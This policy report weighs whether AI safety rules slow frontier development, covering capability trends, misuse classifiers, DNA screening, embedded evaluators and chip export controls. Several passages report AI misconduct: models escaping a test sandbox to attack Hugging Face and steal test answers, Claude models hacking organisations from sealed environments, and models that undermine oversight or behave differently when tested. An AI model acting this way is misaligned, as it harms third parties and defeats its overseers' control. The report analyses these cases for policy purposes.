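Broader measures of capability also show an acceleration, but it started earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared different curves on four such measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, separated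 the index by company and found that most of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same factor, but only in late 2025.

The data can't show that the rules had no effect. If OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster under the rules, it might have fallen eight times faster without them. Over the same period, companies were buying more chips and handing more research to AI, and either change could easily have hidden a small slowdown. There is also no good comparison group, because nearly every American frontier company does business in both California and the EU and so falls under their laws.

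The dates don't fit very well either. Outside estimates cited by gw put the largest training runs at three to four months, so much of the training for the models released around February 2026 must have taken place in 2025. SB 53 was not yet in force then, although companies had known since September that it was coming. The Commission's enforcement powers came half a year later. Any slowdown from those powers would appear, if at all, in models that are only now reaching the public. METR's estimate of AI's effect on the pace of progress at Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to reveal a 1% slowdown.

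The data make a very large effect hard to believe. If the rules had halved OpenAI's pace, its loss would have fallen 14 times faster without them, and nobody has suggested a reason to expect that. OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up about a year apart while facing much the same laws. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would explain the gap without any effect from the law. The better evidence for a small effect is still that the rules don't limit companies' compute or impose waits on research.

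### Late releases and late development

Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for new AI products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but the EU got it in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to American iPhones in October 2024 but to European ones only the next spring, and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for large platforms. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached both the EU and Britain, which has no AI Act, in February 2025, almost three months after its American launch.

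All of these launches came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Privacy and competition law had more to do with the first two than AI safety did. Companies may have been cautious because they knew the Act was coming. But their explanations are weak evidence, since a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay.

The waits also did little to slow development. In May 2023, while the EU was still waiting for Bard, Google moved it to a newer model, PaLM 2. In China, Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could open it to the general public only at the end of August, about five months later, once regulators had approved it. Baidu's researchers had the chatbot throughout, and the company upgraded the underlying model before the public release.

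Meta is a partial exception, because a European regulator did interfere with its training. In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked the company to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta didn't start until May 2025. Losing this data for almost a year may have made its models worse at European languages and references. But Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest model yet, only a month after the pause began. That September it refused to license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to developers in the EU, but this didn't delay Meta's work because the models already existed.

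A late release can slow later development if the lost sales leave a company with less money for chips. Suppose the EU provides a fifth of a company's revenue and every product arrives there three months late in a given year. The company loses at most 5% of that year's revenue. If it then had 5% less compute, development would be delayed by 8 to 16 days, using Alexander's conversion. Investors would probably replace some of the lost money, and the company would have spare chips for research in the meantime.

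### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Safety rules may also fail to make AI safer, whether or not they slow its development. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies. A developer makes a general-purpose AI model and chooses how much to invest in its performance and safety. A specialist then adapts it for particular customers, such as hospitals, and can invest more in both. The companies share the revenue, which depends on the finished product. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company.

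A simple case involving only safety shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and a company pays *x*² to add *x* units. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The developer knows the specialist must reach 1.8 even without its help, so it contributes nothing to safety. It earns 3.6, more than before. The specialist does all the safety work, earns only 0.36, and has no reason to exceed the minimum. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.8. Any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer then earns more by contributing as before.

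A stronger rule on both companies doubles safety and makes both more money. If the developer has to reach 2 and the specialist 4, each adds two units and earns 8 − 4 = 4. Both would have preferred this arrangement from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its share. In the full model, rules on both companies can also improve performance, so a safety rule doesn't always reduce capability.

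Laufer and colleagues prove that a minimum safety standard can backfire in a broad class of cases with quadratic costs like these, provided that the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. This happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level of safety the market would have reached anyway, and never when the rule applies to the developer alone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act target developers, so the model gives little reason to expect them to backfire. The risk is more worrying for laws that mainly regulate the businesses using AI.

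The result depends on strong assumptions. Safety is a single number that the regulator can measure perfectly, and companies either meet the minimum or leave the market. A specialist can add safety but can't reduce it, although Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model sometimes weakens its safeguards. The analysis has only one developer, so it leaves out competition between frontier companies, which may be the main reason they cut corners on safety.

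The model also doesn't include time, so it can't be used to tell whether a rule delays frontier AI. But a weak rule could affect the timing indirectly. Alexander argues that governments overreact after a catastrophe, and that even a small AI accident could do to the industry what 9/11 did to aviation. If a weak rule made such an accident more likely, the restrictions that followed could delay AI far more than the rule itself.

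## Which safeguards reduce risk without changing the pace?

Some safeguards make AI less dangerous and cost developers almost no time. To belong in this group, a safeguard has to meet three conditions:

1. It uses little of the compute that would otherwise go to capability research.
2. It does not hold up training or the company's own use of its models.
3. It lowers a risk that its supporters can name.

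A reasonable limit for "little" is 1% of research compute, which means a delay of less than two days under Gan's formula. The second condition often matters more, because a mandatory wait can delay a company by weeks without using any compute. The third excludes paperwork that doesn't reduce risk, even if it leaves the pace unchanged.

### Classifiers against misuse

A misuse classifier is an extra model that checks users' requests to an AI system and the system's answers, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. It is mainly meant to stop chatbots from helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Companies already train their models to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes get round that training with a "jailbreak".

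*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The company wrote rules about what its model Claude may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making chemical weapons. Anthropic then trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. In tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. But the classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and Claude refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

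A later version of the classifiers adds only about 1% to compute, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Every exchange first goes through a check that needs very little compute because it reuses calculations Claude made while producing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. When Anthropic tried this kind of classifier on every exchange, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased compute by 50%. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that the final system adds a fortieth as much compute.

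The system that uses less computing power also seems to work better. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious weakness but no method that worked across many kinds of question.

Classifiers mostly use compute that would otherwise serve customers, so even the first version need not have slowed research. Customers use 45% of total compute in Gan's calibration, so the first version would have taken about 11% of the total. In the worst case, all of that would have come from research, delaying top-expert-dominating AI by about six weeks. Better engineering cut the worst-case delay to a day and a half, so the later version clearly meets the first condition, while it was doubtful whether the first version did.

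Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they measure how many jailbreaks were blocked, not whether any weapons were prevented. Classifiers also protect a model only while its developer controls how people use it. *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter on AI risk, points out that malicious users can modify an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to bypass its safeguards.

### Screening DNA orders

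Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online. Suppliers can screen each order by checking who the customer is and whether the sequences are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Screening lowers the risk that someone with harmful plans, perhaps developed with the help of AI, can buy the material to carry them out. Because DNA suppliers do the screening, it takes no compute or time from AI developers.

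On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a DNA screening policy that replaces a weaker framework from 2024. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers who receive federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

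The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, so screening presumably costs enough to affect competition. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market.

Several biosecurity experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026), welcomed the policy but found many gaps in it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but isn't sure NIST will get the money for its role. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects that the policy applies only within the United States and doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

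*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards without a treaty, to keep access to the American market.

The evidence that screening works is still limited. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio say that by 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. AI could make screening harder, because biological design tools can produce sequences that current methods miss. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has developed a way to watermark AI-designed proteins so that suppliers could recognise them, but it is only a proof of concept.

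### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Companies that report accidents help others avoid repeating them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI had put the models in an isolated environment for a cybersecurity test, but they broke out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. They were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

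OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check for similar incidents of its own. It found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to discover this.

That is good evidence for the value of disclosure, though it is a single case. It is weaker evidence for a legal duty to report, since the victim had already gone public and neither company could have reported an incident it hadn't noticed. Reporting takes some staff time but doesn't hold up development. A company may stop something because of what it learns, but the cause of that delay is the danger rather than the report.

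Whistleblower protection lowers the risk that a company conceals a danger its employees know about. It uses no compute and doesn't delay anyone's work. Warnings from inside a company can attract attention. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the September calls for a slowdown from the heads of several AI companies came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning. But a single resignation can't show whether legal protection makes people more likely to speak up, or whether their employers then behave more safely.

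### Security for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Securing the weights lowers the risk that criminals or a foreign government will steal a dangerous model and use it without the developer's safeguards.

How much protecting model weights slows development depends on how strong the protection is. A company can limit who may copy the weights, record every access and restrict how much data leaves its network, all while training continues. Protection against a determined government would probably interfere more with daily work, for example if researchers had to use isolated computers or get approval before touching a model. Even so, slowing the whole company by 2.5% would delay development by only about two weeks. But the Center for AI Safety expects that it will take years to strengthen computer security enough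 to contain AI models reliably, so a rule that stopped training until then would amount to a long pause.

Current security is not very good. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post for the AI Futures Project, cites reports that outside security researchers got into Anthropic's systems in October 2026. Westover thinks foreign governments could steal algorithmic innovations as well as models. The innovations are harder to protect because the description of a better training method might fit in an email, while a model's weights are a very large file that a company can keep in a few guarded places.

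### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, and one of them was not yet public. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which a test of the finished model can't reveal. And a model may behave differently if it recognises it is being tested.

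Embedded evaluators can look for these risks from inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company host them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic began hosting a team from METR in October. The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

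OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control over them or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

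A few small teams hardly affect the pace of a company with thousands of employees. They take some of its researchers' time, and their tests use some compute, but training continues while they work.

It is less certain that evaluators reduce risk when AI companies admit them voluntarily, and much of the criticism concerns their independence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose large fines. He expects voluntary evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators earning a fifth of that to eventually apply to work there. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic and no authority that the company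 can't revoke.

The terms of access give the critics some support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower access. Only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes them less useful to a potential whistleblower. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

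Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible and welcomes the pilot, but finds that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may reduce the problem of evaluators leaving for better-paid jobs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it could also delay bad news.

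METR doesn't look like a captured auditor so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed low catastrophic risk as of 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace that the company had already reached the doubling of progress that its safety policy treats as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently" reach that point.

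Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to take much of this on trust, though METR was free to disclose the redactions. The terms were looser in METR's earlier review of several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any company could withdraw partway through, and METR explicitly mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

A government could address Gyges's complaint about authority by giving evaluators the power to halt development. But the measure would then fail the second condition, because an evaluator with doubts could delay training.

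### The six safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Risk addressed | Measured cost | Effect on pace | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Repeated accidents | No figure, mainly staff time | Negligible | One disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Concealed dangers | No figure, and no compute | None | Very little |
| Weight security | Theft of dangerous models | No figure | Small for basic measures, perhaps weeks for protection against governments | Weak, since outsiders have recently broken in |
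| Embedded evaluators | Risks that a company misjudges or keeps quiet | Teams of about six people | Negligible unless they can halt development | METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic |
| Misuse classifiers | Help with weapons | About 1% more compute to run a model, down from 23.7% | A day or two at most | Far fewer successful jailbreaks in the developer's tests |
| DNA screening | Purchase of dangerous sequences | Nothing for AI developers, no figure for suppliers | None | Limited, with NIST's tests still to come |

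Only the classifier entry under "effect on pace" is based on a measurement, the extra compute that classifiers use. The other entries are judgments about how the safeguards work, and the one for weight security is the least certain.

### Tests and staged releases

Testing a finished model before release is a borderline case because it delays public access but not necessarily the company's own work. The same is true of staged release, in which a company first offers a model to a small group of customers, looks for problems and then gradually opens it to everyone. Both lower the risk that millions of people will get access to a dangerous model before anyone understands what it can do. They leave the pace of development unchanged if the restrictions apply only to customers.

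Safety tests run only at the end of development can't prevent accidents that happen before then. Earlier tests cover more risks, but they delay development if the company has to wait for the results each time.

Westover also warns that if every release requires a difficult approval, companies have less reason to release their best models. They would keep using those models internally, and the public would know less about what AI can do.

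### Altman's objection

Altman, who heads a frontier AI company, has said that some safety work slows AI development. In September 2026, he wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs", according to Huamani and Chan. He thought the measures were well worth it but gave no figure for the slowdown. He was describing measures he expected to slow development, so his remark doesn't show that every safeguard does.

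Altman wrote that older company policies focused mainly on releasing finished models. OpenAI now also writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to "significantly increase capability", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*. If a team can write the safety case while engineers prepare the run, the work takes only staff time. But a binding safety case will sometimes change the pace, because its purpose is to stop some training runs.

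The length of such waits is hard to predict. Westover argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory. Strict reviewers would therefore stop development for a long time, while lenient ones would approve nearly everything. He expects commercial pressure to make reviewers lenient, in which case safety cases would cause little delay and prevent little harm.

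The delay from monitoring is easier to estimate, at least the part caused by the extra compute. Suppose AI agents use half of a company's research compute and another model checks everything they do. If the checks added 23.7% to the agents' compute, as the first classifiers did for customers, the company would lose about a tenth of its effective research compute. By Gan's formula, that would delay top-expert-dominating AI by about 19 days. With an overhead of 1%, the delay would be less than a day. These overheads come from checking chats, and monitoring an agent through days of work may be harder.

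If an agent has to wait for a person to approve each unusual action, research could slow much more than the compute figures suggest. Altman's "significant costs" are plausible for this kind of monitoring. They are much less plausible for classifiers on customer traffic and don't apply to DNA screening.

### Risks from speed

None of the six safeguards addresses the risk that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies worried about AI handling the entire process of building its successors. The Center for AI Safety warns that capabilities could then advance too quickly for humans to oversee, producing systems that are very capable but misaligned with human interests. An evaluator might notice this happening, but that alone wouldn't slow it down.

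Rapid progress also weakens safeguards, because people need time to build and use them. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the review covers. If progress is now twice as fast, the progress made in those 16 weeks would previously have taken more than seven months. By the time an outside assessment appears, the company may be working with a considerably more capable model.

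The DNA policy is slower still. The White House issued it 15 months after the deadline, and it doesn't take full effect until October 2027, a month before the median date Kokotajlo gave in August for the Automated Coder. Sentinel Bio's targets are for 2030. A slower pace would give these safeguards more time to work before much more capable AI arrives.

Amodei similarly wrote in September that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. His proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, but also speed limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. As Karpf points out, Amodei runs a company that would benefit if its rivals had to slow down too, so he has an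 interest in such limits. The argument from timing holds regardless of his motives, because evaluators and DNA suppliers can't do years of work in a few months.

Classifiers and evaluators do nothing about economic disruption, and a company with excellent security could still train a model whose goals it doesn't understand. A slower pace would help with risks like these only if people used the extra time well.

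## What happened when governments restricted a technology before?

In the 1970s, scientists and governments tried to hold back genetic engineering, nuclear power and biological weapons, and enough time has passed for the results to be known. The closest case in AI is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022.

### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would have given them DNA from animal viruses, some of which might cause cancer. The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories,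 but there is no well-known case of a scientist defying it. In February 1975, after a seven-month pause, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned those precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to one of four levels of laboratory containment. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow them, but companies could choose whether to. Committees at each university checked compliance, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants.

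Checks on compliance with NIH's rules were loose. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a ring of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results, started again with an approved carrier and still published by June. A journalist made the incident public that autumn.

The guidelines slowed some projects more than others. A Harvard team working on human insulin needed the highest level of containment, and in 1978 it had to fly to a British military laboratory to get it. Genentech, founded in 1976, built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method that didn't require the same containment. In September 1978, it announced that its bacteria had made human insulin. NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years, as no evidence of harm appeared. Some experiments lost a year or more, but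 the field probably lost much less, because researchers could switch to work the rules allowed.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulation restrained electricity companies, which needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so the regulator could refuse to let a finished plant open. Shoreham, a plant on Long Island that cost almost $6 billion, never entered commercial service because state and local officials would not take part in evacuation planning. Government inspectors also visited reactor sites and, from the late 1970s, were stationed at them.

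The clearest measured delay followed a 1971 court ruling that made the US nuclear regulator properly review the environmental effects of each plant. The regulator issued almost no new licences for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures. Other delays built up gradually as new safety rules, often applied to plants already under construction, forced builders to redo finished work, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plants that opened around 1970 had taken about five years to build, while many that opened in the late 1980s had taken more than ten. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the average plant started in 1974 or 1975 cost nearly four times as much as one started in 1966 or 1967, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest.

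Interest made the delays more expensive. A company that had borrowed $1 billion at 12% would owe $1.76 billion if its plant opened five years late. US companies eventually cancelled almost every reactor they ordered after 1973. The first of these to be finished opened in Georgia in 2023, about seven years behind schedule.

Regulation does not explain all of that half-century. Reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, several years before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than companies had expected and borrowing had become expensive. Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. Reactor construction also continued elsewhere. France began a large programme in 1974 and opened more than 50 reactors over the next 25 years.

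### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and by the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, 14 years after the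 treaty took effect, when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain.

Soviet scientists used the new genetic methods to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the kinds of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to put off. Scientists who published their results and knew each other had followed the request, but it did not stop a secret military programme.

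The treaty therefore did not visibly delay the country that most needed restraining. Most other members seem to have complied, but this is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, since many had little use for biological weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and expected little military benefit from biological ones.

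### Restricting chips

Export controls on chips directly limit an input to AI. American companies design most of the best AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the best chips and the equipment for making them. The controls were meant to stop Chinese companies from buying enough compute for frontier AI or making their own. Exporters have to check who their customers are, and prosecutors can charge those who knowingly break the rules.

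The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since then as expanding "in fits and starts". But some of the changes relaxed them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to the A800 and H800, slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
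| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights |
| April to August 2025 | Government blocks Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, then allows it in return for 15% of the revenue |
| May 2025 | Government announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the faster H200 in return for a 25% share |
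| November 2026 | New rule covers rented compute and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The November rule addresses a very large gap in the controls, which until then mostly concerned where a chip was, so a Chinese company could rent a restricted chip in Malaysia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more compute than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips supply. Linked data centres count as one towards this limit. Where a data centre already served such customers, the deadline for getting a licence is 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,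 except for qualifying American-headquartered buyers.

It isn't clear how long this stricter approach will last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, but says something in between is more likely.

### How compute and know-how got through

Chinese companies had time to stockpile chips. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US export controls began. For the following year, Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 and H800 in China. In 2023, China's largest internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

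Smuggling added much more. *No Red Flags*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s.

Rented compute was on a similar scale. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimated that China remotely uses foreign compute equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026, and forecast a rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came three weeks before the new rule, which might prevent much of that growth. It is disputed whether all the earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster considers some of the November rule's assertions about them contestable.

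Chinese developers have also used distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. This doesn't require importing chips, and it gives the follower some of the benefit of compute that the leader paid for. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on China's access to American technology, lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the ways Chinese companies stayed close to the frontier. According to the post, the US government and American AI companies acted against all three in November. Distillation's contribution is harder to determine, since nobody outside the companies can count what went into their training data.

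Despite these leaks, the controls have probably kept a lot of compute out of China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that 72% of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. China's own chips don't yet fill the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They attribute the weakness of Huawei's chips to the export controls.

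### The gap between Chinese and American models

Most published measures of the gap between China and the United States compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. This comparison can stand in for one between the countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days ago a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

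The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports a similar lag for slightly older models, of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

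The measured lag of open models also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, in which case the smaller figures understate the lag.

| What the test covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
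|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity, slightly older models | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

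These figures leave out unreleased models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so the true American lead could easily be a month or two longer, unless Chinese companies hold back their best models for as long.

### How much of the gap did the controls cause?

The delay caused by US chip export controls is the gap between American and Chinese models today minus the gap that would exist if the United States had kept selling chips freely. If China is three months behind today, the controls caused a three-month delay if it would otherwise have drawn level, no delay if it would have been three months behind anyway, and a six-month delay if it would have been three months ahead.

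A company can be behind for reasons other than restricted access to chips. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, but Raschka puts its model Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice Kimi's lag.

The gap can also understate the delay, because followers learn from the leader. Scott Alexander equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, which implies that America's sevenfold advantage should put China 10 to 21 months behind. Nobody has measured a gap that large in general ability. Rented chips explain part of the difference, and distillation and published research probably explain much of the rest. Chinese developers might be following the frontier closely and still be well behind where they would have been with more chips.

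The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how long the controls delayed China. Without them, China might have received 20% of the world's AI compute instead of 10%, and the United States 62% instead of 72%. In that case, the United States would have had about three times as much compute as China, and China would have been four to nine months closer to the frontier. This estimate is probably too high because the conversion already overestimates the gap, and it also depends on the 20% figure, which is a guess.

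None of this would delay transformative AI if an American company builds it first. The controls might bring it forward, because chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American companies. In the example above, American companies have 16% more compute than they would without the controls. By Gan's formula, that would end an 18-month takeoff about 26 days sooner. The controls could delay the first transformative AI only indirectly, for instance if American companies felt less pressure from Chinese rivals and chose to go more slowly.

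The November chip rule may soon provide better evidence of the controls' effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. If it widened soon after the leaks closed, that would be much better evidence than its size today. But the action against distillation came in the same month, so its effect would be hard to separate from that of the chip rule.

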